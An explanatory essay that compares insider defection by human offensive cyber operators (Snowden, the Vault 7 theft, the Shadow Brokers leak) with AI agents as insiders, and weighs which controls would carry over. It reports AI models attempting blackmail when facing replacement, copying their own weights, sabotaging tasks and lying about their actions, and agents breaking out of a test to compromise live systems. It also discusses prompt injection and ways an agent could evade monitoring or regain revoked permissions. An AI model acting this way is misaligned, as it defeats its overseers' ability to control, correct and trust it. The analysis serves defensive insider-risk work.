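# Insider defection among offensive cyber operators as an analogy for AI agents

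## What offensive cyber operators are trusted with, and why AI agents are compared to them

Offensive cyber operators break into or disrupt foreign computer systems for intelligence agencies and military commands. Their employers have to trust them with material that would do great damage if others obtained it. Some operators and other trusted staff have gone against their employers. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave NSA documents to journalists in 2013. In 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing, under the name Vault 7, hacking material that a Central Intelligence Agency programmer had taken from the agency. Governments have begun to give cyber work to AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. Several writers on security have proposed treating these agents as a new kind of insider.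 How much that helps depends on whether controls that agencies built for people would also restrain software.

### What a hacking unit holds

Hacking units keep their tools and access secret, but past leaks have shown in general what they hold. Their exploits are code that uses software flaws to gain access. The most prized are zero-day exploits, which use a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not patched. Once inside a machine, the operator usually installs an implant, a program that hides there and waits for commands. Commands and stolen files travel through attack servers, which are computers the agency has rented or taken over so that the victim cannot easily trace the traffic back to the agency. A unit also holds implants already running in foreign networks, stolen passwords that still work, and knowledge of how its targets' networks fit together, who runs them,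 and what it has already taken.

Whoever receives a stolen exploit can use it in their own attacks. A leaked list of attack servers lets victims search their old logs and work out which intrusions came from the same state, while a leaked target list shows a foreign government what the agency wanted and how far it got. Nearly all of this material is data, so a thief can copy it without removing the original, and the agency may not notice until someone publishes or uses the copy.

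Operators are only some of the people who can reach this material. Developers write the exploits and implants. Exploitation analysts study a target's network and look for ways in. System administrators keep the unit's own computers running, which requires privileged access, the right to read, copy or change what ordinary users cannot. An administrator who takes no part in any operation may still be able to copy the tools for all of them. Contractors from private firms fill many of these posts.

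### Insiders and defection

An *insider* is someone or something with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, information or tools. *Defection* is using that access against the organisation's instructions or interests, whatever the motive. Describing an AI agent's conduct as defection does not imply that the agent has a grievance.

Official definitions come close to this. In 2012, the US National Insider Threat Task Force, which guides federal agencies' insider programmes, defined the insider threat as the danger of insiders using their access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to damage national security. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes this wording and builds on it. "Unwittingly" matters for AI because it allows an agency to count a harm without first settling what the insider intended.

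Paul Martin, a former head of the British government's personnel security authority, and Sarah Mercer, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, define a human insider as any person who "betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways" (*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, 2025). They replace "person" with "entity" to cover AI. This definition includes only wrongdoers. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), an earlier preprint of the article, records that the British authority dropped a definition of this kind in 2023 and now counts everyone with authorised access or inside knowledge as an insider. The newer definition is more useful for judging controls, since a control has to work on people before anyone knows which of them will defect.

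Insiders defect in several ways. Some leak material to the press or the public, and some sell it to a foreign state, a criminal group or a broker. Others hoard material at home and may never show it to anyone, but a house or a private laptop is far easier to steal from than a secure building. Still others take nothing but go beyond their orders, using their access for a purpose or against a target that nobody approved. Terry Childs, a network engineer for the city of San Francisco, shut his employer out of parts of its network, and Pistillo and colleagues list his case beside those of spies and leakers.

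In the most visible incidents involving AI agents, the agents also acted beyond their orders. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) describes two such incidents. In June 2026, an agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on an Australian government statistics portal. In July, agents broke out of a controlled test, in which their safeguards had been reduced, and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

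### What an AI operator is

An *AI operator* is an AI agent with the tools, credentials and targets of an offensive cyber operator. It is built around a trained model, which consists of *weights*, the numbers that training produced. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the weights are themselves a target for theft. They do nothing until a computer loads and runs them. Each running copy is an *instance*, with its own task, memory and credentials.

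An instance produces text, and other software turns that text into action. The software sends the instance its instructions, extracts the commands from the reply, runs them on real machines, and returns the results so that the instance can choose the next step. Martin and Mercer make the same distinction, using "AI system" to mean a language model together with any search, memory, information sources and tools its builders have attached.

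The division between an AI operator's power to act and its tendency to act one way or another affects everything an agency might do to keep it in line. The power lies in the surrounding software and the credentials, and an instance that loses both can only produce text. The tendency lies largely in the weights, which every instance of a model shares. Unlike human operators, who each have their own upbringing and career, instances of one model come out of the same training and differ only in what each has been told and has read since.

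AI agents' credentials are already a weak point. MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn* covers an industry event on government networks where Nitin Pillai of the security firm Appgate named three gaps in current deployments: agents lack their own identities, agencies see little of what agents do, and nobody can quickly switch off a compromised one. Appgate sells products for this problem, but Pillai's point about identity is easy to check, because when an agent uses its user's login, the log shows the user rather than the agent.

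### What governments are known to be doing

The public record for 2026 is mostly American, and it has less detail on more aggressive work. Pistillo and colleagues report that AI models now run on the Department of War's classified networks, that more than 1.3 million people have used the department's GenAI.mil platform, and that the Congressional Research Service lists cyber operations among national security agencies' uses of AI.

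US Army Cyber Command has spoken most openly. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) describes Task Force Lexington, a team of about a dozen that the command set up in April. The team began with agents for a few jobs, including exploitation analyst, and has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, a unit whose human equivalent defends networks. The agents train in a sealed-off sandbox before they work on the Army's own network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said "we're treating each one of these agents just like a human operator", by which he seems to have meant a beginner with few permissions. He said that no agent had strayed so far and that the command would loosen the guardrails gradually. This is his own account of tightly restricted agents, and no outside body has checked it. MeriTalk's *Army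 Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that Eubank also said the command was applying agents to missions to "attack the network", and that for now a human stayed in the loop for all work.

The same command is also seeking agents that work with much less supervision. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, describes ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme to build agents that navigate an adversary's systems on their own and "neutralize" targets, which may mean disabling or deleting them. A document for contractors describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) adds that the project page requires the agent to "operate with minimal human oversight", and that the agents are to report back as little as possible and destroy themselves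 when they finish. In one scenario shown to vendors, an agent loaded onto a laptop finds other devices on the network and builds copies of itself adapted to each one. Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working tool exists. If one does, the features that hide it from the enemy would also leave its owners with little to review afterwards.

The NSA's use of AI is the closest of any agency's to the work that Snowden's documents described, but the evidence for it is second-hand. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, the Financial Times reported that the agency was using Mythos, a model Anthropic has released only to selected institutions, "for offensive cyber operations", with half a dozen Anthropic engineers posted inside the agency to help. One person close to the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks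 in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether anyone had used it in a live operation. The NSA would neither confirm nor deny the story, and Anthropic did not comment. Semafor's *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking* repeats the claim without adding evidence. Pistillo and colleagues, citing other press reports, describe a milder use, mainly scanning for exploitable flaws. The two descriptions are compatible, since a flaw has to be found before it can be either fixed or exploited.

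None of these accounts describes an AI agent carrying out a real intrusion for the US government from start to finish. The AI operator is still partly a forecast, though an Army command is asking companies to build one.

### The argument that AI models are insiders

The fullest statement of the analogy for government is a June 2026 memo by Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy organisation. They reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and actions that can damage national security, whether on purpose or not. AI models on classified networks have authorised access. As evidence of damaging actions, the memo mostly cites experiments in which models have leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, and lied about what they had done.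 Models in service could act in these ways because of a mistake or because of misalignment, a difference between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intended.

Pistillo and colleagues concede that behaviour in artificial, adversarial tests may not recur in deployment. The incidents of June and July 2026 partly make up for this weakness in the evidence, because those agents broke into real systems belonging to other people. But they were not working inside a government agency with secrets to leak, and nobody has published a case of an AI agent leaking a state's hacking tools.

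In the memo, Pistillo and colleagues also describe what they call a coverage gap. Most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", because their drafters had only people to consider. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), does the same. An agency can therefore comply with its insider programme without ever applying it to the AI agents on its network. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that AI models may pose a higher risk than people do, since programmes for people are already running. They recommend adversarial testing of each model in the setting where it will work, continuous monitoring, and controls that would hold even if a model evaded both. Apollo Research has a professional interest in such testing, though the advice may still be sound.

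The gap has narrowed since June, at least on paper. In September, CISA revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide for the first time since 2020 and added guidance on artificial intelligence (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*). The guide also covers machine identities, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). In October, CISA, the NSA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, 2026).

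Companies seem to have moved faster. Help Net Security reports that 78% of 600 corporate security chiefs surveyed by the security vendor Trellix already count AI agents and machine identities as insider risks. But classifying agents as risks doesn't let a company see what they are doing. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access* cites a US defence counterintelligence bulletin in which 44% of organisations surveyed had little or no view of their AI agents' activity.

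### How far the likeness goes

Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people. Martin and Mercer's work offers a way to test this strong claim. They drew on known cases to list variables on which human insiders differ, and they argue that the same variables make sense for AI. The six main variables in the preprint are intentionality, external influence, covertness, timing, access and competence. The journal version omits competence, and both versions include accountability among their additional variables.

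*Access* applies to AI agents in almost the same way as to people. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to reach more information than people do, because organisations deploy them to process large volumes of it. Both kinds of insider also tend to accumulate permissions over time, and an agent might persuade a human manager to grant more. A further worry in a hacking unit, with both people and agents, is that the job consists of getting into systems without permission. *Competence*, the capacity to do harm, also applies to AI models, and theirs is growing.

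*External influence* works differently on human operators and AI systems. A foreign service that wants to recruit a human operator has to find that person, approach them and offer something. An AI system may follow hostile instructions planted in the material it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Because an AI operator reads files on an adversary's machines, the adversary can attempt this from the start of every operation.

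*Timing* also differs. Most known human insiders turned after they joined rather than infiltrating deliberately. An AI system can acquire a harmful tendency after deployment, through new data, altered instructions or interference, but it can also have one from training, in which case every instance has it. In their preprint, Martin and Mercer thought an AI system was unlikely to turn hostile merely because its owners were about to retire it. In the journal article, they dropped that passage and cited an experiment in which a model facing replacement chose blackmail, though they called the test contrived.

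The sources disagree most over *covertness* and *intentionality*. Martin and Mercer expect AI insiders to be harder to detect than human ones, partly because their training data may include every published insider case. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, their first short statement of the argument, also reported findings that some models were capable of "scheming". The journal article, however, denies that misleading output signifies scheming, on the ground that language models lack consciousness or self-awareness in the human sense. That ground seems weak for security purposes, because a false entry in an operation's log misleads the reviewer whatever happened inside the model. Intention matters more when an agency chooses its remedy, because threats and appeals to loyalty can only work on something that takes them into account.

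The comparison is weakest on *accountability*. A person who leaks may go to prison, but Martin and Mercer find it unclear whether an AI system can meaningfully answer for its actions, and there is no agreement on who should answer in its place.

So the memo's phrase fits the harm and the position from which an insider does it. An exploit is equally lost whether a contractor or an AI agent leaks it. But the phrase does not fit the causes of defection, as the memo's own recommendations show. Pistillo and colleagues want to put models through adversarial tests in the setting where they will work, and Martin and Mercer point out that such tests can be automated, run in large numbers and finished quickly, which no agency could do with a job applicant.

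Martin and Mercer set out in a table how the usual measures against human insiders might map onto AI. Most of the measures that apply after hiring have a counterpart, but some of the counterparts apply to people rather than to the AI. Awareness training becomes training for the AI's users, communication becomes communication with the human workforce, and in the accompanying text deterrence targets outsiders who might try to subvert the system. Access controls and monitoring do apply to the AI system itself.

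Whether a control would work on an AI operator depends partly on why it works on people. Some controls work because the insider needs something the organisation can withhold, such as a credential, a network connection or a colleague's approval. An AI operator is in the same position, so these controls have a fair chance of carrying over. Others depend on facts about human beings, such as that they fear prison, have a past that investigators can look into, or cannot be in two places at once, and those facts may be false of an AI operator. Some controls may not have worked well on people either. Martin and Mercer, who want personnel security extended to AI, admit that many of its methods rest on limited evidence.

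## Two insiders with administrator rights: Snowden and the Vault 7 theft

Edward Snowden used administrator rights on the NSA's network to copy its files in bulk. In 2022 a jury found that Joshua Schulte, a programmer, had done much the same at the CIA. Neither agency seems to have noticed until the material began to appear publicly.

The evidence on both men has gaps. No court has tried Snowden, and the main official account of what he did comes from a congressional committee that never interviewed him. Lawyers contested the evidence against Schulte in two trials, but much of what happened on the CIA's network left no trace.

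### Snowden's route to the files

The fullest official account of the Snowden case is the House Intelligence Committee's partly redacted *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which begins well before he worked at the NSA. The CIA hired him as an employee in August 2006 for an entry-level job maintaining communications systems. Within three months he had written to the agency's inspector general because he felt his supervisor was targeting him unfairly. At his first foreign post, a supervisor recorded six counselling sessions with him in about six months. In 2008 he flew home against orders, and his superiors recommended that he not return to the post.

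The CIA's doubts about Snowden did not reach the NSA in time. The House Intelligence Committee found that when a contractor put him forward for NSA work in 2009, NSA security staff checked the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database, saw nothing against him, and approved him on 7 April. The CIA updated his entry on 20 April. The text of the update is redacted, but it was serious enough for the CIA to refuse him access to its information the following year. Investigators who renewed his clearance in 2011 did not speak to his CIA supervisors, and a later government review called their work "incomplete".

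At the end of March 2012, Snowden moved to Hawaii to work for Dell as a system administrator at an NSA centre. His job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. His supervisors considered his work adequate, though he often arrived in the afternoon.

That June Snowden installed a software patch that crashed a group of classified servers and cut several NSA sites off from the network. A manager sent the administrators a sarcastic email asking who had done it. Snowden replied to everyone, copied in an executive several levels up, and accused the manager of "evasion and finger-pointing". The next day, the NSA official who oversaw the contract told him that his reply was "totally UNACCEPTABLE". Snowden apologised, and the manager accepted the apology. The committee dates the start of his mass copying to 12 July, less than three weeks after the rebuke.

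None of his methods took advanced skill. He started with two bulk-download programs that administrators already had on the network for ordinary purposes, and gave them lists of internal web addresses generated by simple scripts. He then used his administrator rights to search other employees' personal network drives and copy what interested him. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he also asked several colleagues for their credentials to open files he could not access himself, and one of those colleagues later lost his clearance and resigned. Snowden has publicly denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers.

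Snowden's copying set off no alarm for unusual network traffic, because moving large amounts of data was his job. A fellow administrator noticed that Snowden's personal drive was far fuller than most and asked him about it. Snowden gave the plausible answer that he was downloading patches, and the committee describes no further enquiry.

Snowden also had to get the files out of the building. He knew that the network logged what users did on standard workstations and that an attempt to remove data would alert security staff. In August 2012 he asked for a hybrid machine that had its own processor and hard drive but displayed a desktop running on a central server. Such machines were common at the Hawaii site, so the request needed no special approval. The committee says that this setup created a loophole the NSA had not known about, and that he carried the files out on removable media. The technical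 details are blacked out.

According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden had been copying secrets for two months when, in September 2012, he took the entry test for a staff job in Tailored Access Operations, then the NSA's hacking unit. The committee says he had found the test and its answers among the documents he had taken, and that he passed. The unit offered him a post at around $70,000 a year, but he thought he deserved a grade that paid nearly $120,000, and he never joined.

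In December 2012 Snowden contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald under a false name, and in January the film-maker Laura Poitras. In late March 2013 he moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, as an analyst in an NSA centre that defended military networks against foreign hackers. The new job gave him access to more documents, but his new desk did not have the hybrid machine, so after hours he drove twenty minutes back to his old desk to take them out. He had no work reason to visit the old building, but nobody seems to have asked why he was there.

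On 15 May Snowden told his supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid medical leave, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen began looking for him on 3 June, after his leave ran out, and reported him to the NSA on 5 June, the day Greenwald published the first story. Snowden then named himself as the source. He flew on to Moscow on 23 June, and Russia granted him asylum that August.

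### What remains in dispute about Snowden

The House Intelligence Committee called its work a review rather than an investigation. To avoid disturbing a possible prosecution, its staff did not interview Snowden or anyone the Justice Department might call as a witness, and they did not speak to his NSA co-workers and supervisors. They spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with those co-workers and supervisors. Much of the committee's account of his character and opinions is therefore second-hand at best. The dates it gives for emails, job changes and flights are more reliable.

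In The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received documents from Snowden, attacked the committee's published summary. The summary called Snowden a "serial exaggerator and fabricator" and gave six examples, four of which Gellman called "egregiously false". Gellman had seen Army papers with a diagnosis of stress fractures in both of Snowden's shins, whereas the committee had said that he left Army training with shin splints rather than broken legs. Gellman also gave the number and test date of the high-school equivalency diploma that the committee said Snowden had never earned.

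The full text of the review, which came out three months later, partly supports Gellman. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) relays a press report that the longer version contains evidence against the summary's claims about Snowden's injuries and education. In a footnote, the committee concedes that untreated shin splints can become stress fractures. In another, it mentions the diploma records but counters them with a 2006 web post in which Snowden said that he had no diploma of any kind. The committee also claimed in the summary that he doctored his CIA performance evaluations, but in the full text it describes him changing the font in the evaluation software. Gellman writes that Snowden had reported a security hole, was demonstrating it with his supervisor's permission, and altered only how the page looked.

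Gellman also doubted the story of the stolen test answers. He wrote that the military gives that exam to new recruits, and that a certified engineer with years of experience would hardly have needed to cheat. He guessed that the claim came from a Booz Allen executive. The full review cites a magazine article that quotes the NSA's deputy director. He was better placed to know than a Booz Allen executive, but the evidence behind his statement is not public.

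These corrections weaken the committee's portrayal of Snowden as a habitual liar, but they do much less to weaken its account of how he got the files, which is the part that matters for judging controls. Gellman acknowledged that he has an interest in the matter because his reporting relied on the documents. He also agreed that Snowden had lied about his medical leave.

Snowden is commonly said to have taken 1.5 million documents, a figure that the House Intelligence Committee called an estimate in the statement that accompanied the review. Gellman's article for The Century Foundation quotes two intelligence chiefs on where such figures came from. Michael Flynn, who then ran the Defense Intelligence Agency, said "we assume that he took" everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA, said that his agency could count only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". The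 figure is therefore closer to an upper limit than a count. *Working Thread*, Marcy Wheeler's critical page-by-page commentary on the review at emptywheel, notes that it leaves out another 374,000 blank documents, about a fifth of the combined total. By August 2016 the press had published or cited less than a tenth of one percent of the 1.5 million, or fewer than 1,500 documents. Access logs can show what an insider might have taken, and the NSA's were good enough to reconstruct much of Snowden's method, but they did not establish how much he took.

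What happened to the rest is also uncertain. Snowden says he has not shared the full collection with anyone. The committee says he has been in contact with Russian intelligence services since arriving in Moscow, but the only evidence in the unredacted text that he shared documents is a remark by a Russian member of parliament. The Pentagon reviewed all 1.5 million documents as though an adversary might hold them.

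The dispute over Snowden's motive is mostly about dates. Snowden has said that his "breaking point" came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, testified to Congress about surveillance. The House Intelligence Committee replies that the mass copying had begun eight months earlier, just after the quarrel about the patch. According to emptywheel, Snowden says the July 2012 copying was part of his work, which included moving files from Maryland to Hawaii. That may be true, and it would explain why nobody objected at the time. But he was already moving toward a leak by December 2012, when he was asking Greenwald for a way to send documents securely, though Clapper's testimony may have settled his decision.

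The committee favors resentment of his managers as the explanation, largely because the two dates are close together. Its evidence on his opinions is inconsistent. One colleague from an earlier posting remembered Snowden saying that the government had overreached on surveillance, while another remembered him having no qualms about the legality of the NSA's work. He told the European Parliament that he had raised concerns with more than ten officials. The committee found no evidence of this, though a spoken remark to a colleague might not leave any. He also searched the drives of people deciding on a job he had applied for, looking for files on hiring and promotion. This suggests that his purpose was not purely public, but he may have both wanted a promotion and objected to surveillance.

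Snowden also said in 2013 that he had "carefully evaluated every single document I disclosed", as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Hill Report NSA Leaker Snowden Maintains Contact with Russian Intel Services*. The committee counters that the vast majority of what he removed had nothing to do with privacy. The two claims do not directly conflict, because he was describing the documents he disclosed and the committee was describing everything it believed he had taken.

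Courts later ruled against the best-known programme Snowden exposed, the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised collection on that scale. A second appeals court agreed in *United States v. Moalin* (2020) and added that the programme might also have been unconstitutional. Congress had by then ended the programme, which NBC News' *House Committee* credits to Snowden's disclosures. These rulings strengthen the case that he exposed something the public had a right to know about, but they do not cover the military and foreign-intelligence files that made up most of what he took. They also do not affect whether the episode counts as defection, because that does not depend on whether the organisation's instructions were lawful.

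### The theft from the CIA's development network

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it held hacking tools from the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence. Its first release contained 8,761 documents, according to SecurityWeek. They described how to break into Apple and Android phones and turn internet-connected televisions into listening devices. Prosecutors later told a jury that intelligence operations around the world had stopped immediately.

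The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (17 October 2017) concluded that an agency employee had stolen at least 180 gigabytes of data, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, in the spring of 2016. The task force could not narrow the range because the network the data came from kept too few records of what its users did. It described its findings on the scope and timing of the loss as "educated assumptions".

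That network, DevLAN, was where the centre's developers wrote their tools and stored them. It stood apart from the CIA's main office network, which had better safeguards. The task force listed what it lacked:

- Most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented, so a user could reach many that had nothing to do with their own task.
- Users shared administrator-level passwords.
- There were no effective controls on removable media such as thumb drives.
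- Old data stayed available to users indefinitely.
- The CIA had installed neither user activity monitoring, which records and reviews what each account does, nor thorough auditing of the servers.

DevLAN had nevertheless passed its official security certification, and the task force accepted that it met every agency requirement of the time. The main fault therefore lay in the requirements. The CIA had let the owners of specialised "mission systems" such as DevLAN largely oversee their own security, reasoning that they needed speed and flexibility, and no single officer could make every system secure. The task force wrote that the centre had prioritised "building cyber weapons at the expense of securing their own systems".

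The CIA discovered the theft a year later, because WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that if the thief had worked for a foreign state that kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems. Counts of insider cases may therefore miss people who sell to one careful buyer, since their thefts don't become public the way a published leak does.

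The CIA gave frequent security reviews and training to "privileged users", a category that included administrators of the main network but not administrators of mission systems or developers with unusual access. The task force found that there had been warning signs about a person or persons with access, but that the medical office, human resources, security, counterintelligence and line managers had not combined what each of them knew.

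The CIA had less excuse for all this than the NSA had in 2012. SecurityWeek's *CIA Unit That Crafts Hacking Tools Didn't Protect Itself* points out that the theft took place almost three years after Snowden's disclosures, and the task force admitted that the agency had moved too slowly after breaches elsewhere in government. WikiLeaks obtained the developers' code repository and internal documentation pages, but the task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not get the better protected "Gold folder", which held the finished tools.

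### The case against Joshua Schulte

Suspicion soon fell on Schulte, who had helped write the tools at CIA headquarters and had left the agency after falling out with colleagues and supervisors. At trial, prosecutors presented the theft as the end of a long office dispute. He had quarrelled with a fellow developer, complained to managers, and come to believe they were ignoring him. According to TRT World's *Ex-staffer convicted in 'biggest theft' of secret info in CIA history*, prosecutors said he set out "to burn to the ground" what he had helped to build.

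Schulte's administrator rights were part of the dispute. According to the prosecution, managers moved the two men apart in the spring of 2016, and Schulte lost his rights over his old branch's projects. He used his remaining privileges to restore some of those rights, and managers reprimanded him. In mid-April, administrators removed his rights over the system that held the developers' documentation, but they overlooked a login to the server it ran on, which still worked.

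Prosecutors said he used this login on 20 April. The documentation system was a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose entire state administrators can save and later restore. Schulte restored a state saved a few days earlier, before the CIA removed his administrator rights, which gave him those rights again. He copied the backup files, returned the machine to its previous state, and deleted log files that would have recorded his access. The judge's jury instructions, reproduced in emptywheel's *The Josh Schulte Trial Moves to Deliberations* (2022), likewise list unauthorised access between 18 and 20 April, the copying of the backup files on or about 20 April, and commands sent on DevLAN to manipulate a system's state.

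In March 2020, the jury in the first trial found Schulte guilty of contempt of court and making false statements but, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, could not agree on the espionage and hacking charges. His lawyer, Sabrina Shroff, had argued that nobody could be sure who took the data, because the network was "the farthest thing from being secure" and hundreds of people could get into it.

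The CIA's own findings supported her argument. To prove who stole a file, investigators would normally establish which account opened it, who was using that account, and where the copy went. Each of these steps was difficult on DevLAN. The servers lacked proper auditing, so there was only a patchy record of which accounts had opened which files. Because people shared administrator passwords, even a clear record of an administrator's login might not identify the person behind it. Without effective control of removable media, a copy could leave the building undetected. The year's delay also meant that investigators had to reconstruct the events of a spring evening from whatever data survived.

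Prosecutors therefore had to build their case from indirect evidence. They matched the material that WikiLeaks published to a particular backup, used traces left on the server to argue that someone had copied that backup on 20 April, and tied Schulte to the server at that hour. Each step required expert testimony about an obscure system and gave the defence something to attack. Nobody outside the jury room can say how much the missing logs contributed to the deadlock, but with a full audit trail, prosecutors could have answered Shroff's main point directly.

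At his second trial, in 2022, Schulte defended himself and made the same argument. He told the jurors that "hundreds of people could have stolen it" and that the CIA and the FBI had made him a scapegoat. This time the jury convicted him on nine counts, four of them for espionage and four for computer hacking. Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023) reports that Judge Jesse Furman threw out an obstruction charge in August 2023 but upheld the rest. Furman found "more than sufficient" evidence for the espionage and hacking convictions, according to a news report on myMotherLode. The lack of logs made guilt harder to prove and probably led to the second trial, but it did not make proof impossible.

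A third trial, on unrelated charges of possessing child sexual abuse images, also ended in conviction, and in February 2024 Furman sentenced Schulte to 40 years for all the convictions. In July 2025, Furman refused to suspend the forfeiture of Schulte's seized hard drives while an appeal was pending, according to Lee's *In Josh Schulte Case Press Won Some CIPA Unsealing Now Electronics Sold*. No higher court is publicly known to have overturned the convictions.

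### Neither man was an operator

There is no public evidence that either man defected while running a mission. Snowden maintained the NSA's internal computers and then analysed foreign hackers to help defend military networks. He did not take an offer from the unit that carries out intrusions. Schulte wrote tools for other people to use. An offensive cyber operator can also do harm by, for example, turning an implant on an unapproved target or warning the victim, but neither case involved anything of the kind. The two cases are therefore weak evidence about whether people who carry out intrusions tend to defect.

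The Snowden and Vault 7 cases are better evidence about administrator rights on the home network than about operators in foreign systems. For an agency that uses AI agents, this shifts some of the concern away from agents working in foreign systems. An agent that maintains the unit's servers or helps write its exploits is much closer to Snowden's or Schulte's position, even if it never touches a target. It should probably face controls at least as strict as those on an agent that does.

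Agencies may also find it harder to keep these jobs apart when software does them. A human operator needs training, a transfer and a new manager to become an administrator, whereas an AI operator needs only a few more credentials, and there will often be a practical reason to grant them. The self-copying agents of the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme, for example, would each be both a developer and an operator. If such an agent could also fetch code from the unit's main repository, a single defection could expose its current mission and the tools for all the unit's operations.

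Some features of the two thefts would apply to AI agents almost unchanged. Snowden's copying went unnoticed because it resembled his work. Many AI agents also read or move files in bulk as part of their work, so an alarm triggered by unusual volumes could miss their thefts too. Snowden also got around his account's limits by asking colleagues for their credentials, which an AI agent could do by sending a message. And if the prosecution's account of Schulte is right, the CIA revoked his rights but left him a way to regain them. AI agents often run on virtual machines that administrators routinely save and restore, so restoring an old saved state could bring back permissions that an agency believed it had withdrawn.

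The personal warning signs in these cases apply less well to AI agents. Both men quarrelled with their managers in writing before the thefts, and a more attentive employer might have looked at them more closely. An AI agent may misuse its access without having quarrelled with anyone, and misalignment that comes from training has no equivalent of those written disputes.

An agency could act against a suspect AI agent on weaker evidence than the government needed against Schulte, because it could shut down every instance of the model the same afternoon without persuading a jury. It would still need good logs to decide what to do next. If several instances shared one credential, as the CIA's developers shared passwords, the agency could not tell which instance copied the files or what instructions it had received. It would then struggle to determine whether the cause was one instance's bad instructions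 or a fault in the weights they all share.

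## The Shadow Brokers leak and other losses of hacking tools and skills

In August 2016, while the CIA still knew nothing of the Vault 7 theft, a person or group using the name Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA hacking tools on public websites. Nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers or shown that an insider was their source. The tools may equally have come from a computer where an NSA operator had left them behind, or from a foreign intelligence service's break-in.

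### The auction and the releases

On 13 August the Shadow Brokers announced that they had hacked the Equation Group, the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky's name for a highly skilled hacking team that most researchers took to be part of the NSA. According to Defense One's *Did the NSA Get Hacked?* (2016), they offered two encrypted archives, giving away the password to one as proof and selling the password to the other for bitcoin. The asking price was a million bitcoin, then worth more than $550 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Stolen NSA cyberweapons are legitimate threat and 'keys to the kingdom'*. Early in the auction, IBTimes UK counted five payments worth $68 in total. The sellers had either badly misjudged the market or wanted attention more than money.

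The free archive was mostly a kit for breaking into network equipment, including some made by Cisco and Fortinet. The security writer Bruce Schneier noted in *Major NSA/Equation Group Leak* (2016) that it contained installation scripts, settings for the servers that control implants, and exploits for particular routers and firewalls.

The Shadow Brokers released more files over the following months, and a large cache on 14 April 2017. That cache held tools for attacking Windows computers, including DoublePulsar, an implant that opens a hidden way into a machine; FuzzBunch, a program for managing DoublePulsar and other tools; and several exploits. Attackers used one of these exploits, EternalBlue, a month later in the WannaCry ransomware outbreak.

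The best evidence that the tools were the NSA's came from Snowden's documents. Within a week of the announcement, Biddle (2016) matched the files to an unpublished secret draft manual in *The NSA Leak Is Real, Snowden Documents Confirm*. The manual instructed NSA staff to track one of their programs with a particular 16-character string. The same string appeared 14 times in the leaked code of a program called SECONDDATE, according to IBTimes UK's *New Snowden documents confirm leaked cyberweapons do belong to the NSA*. A forger would have needed to see the manual to know the string. Kaspersky separately found that the leaked code closely resembled Equation Group malware it had already studied. Neither finding explained how the files had leaked.

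### Where the tools may have come from

How the tools left the NSA's control and who published them are separate questions. A foreign service could have published files that an insider sold to it or that its own hackers found on a carelessly managed computer.

Many early commentators thought the files came from an attack server, because the first archive looked like what an operator might keep on one. The security researcher Claudio Guarnieri thought they might have come from a listening post or a "trampoline", meaning a relay for attacks on network equipment (Fortune, 2016). *Probe of leaked U.S. NSA hacking tools examines operative's 'mistake'* (Menn and Walcott, 2016) reported in September 2016 that the official investigation was focusing on a similar theory. Four people with direct knowledge of the investigation said that an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer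 and that Russian hackers had found them.

Those four people were anonymous and were describing only a theory. The Daily Beast's *NSA 'Mistake' May Have Allowed Hack*, which summarises the report, dates the mistake to about three years earlier and adds that the operative might have exposed the tools on purpose, which would make an insider responsible.

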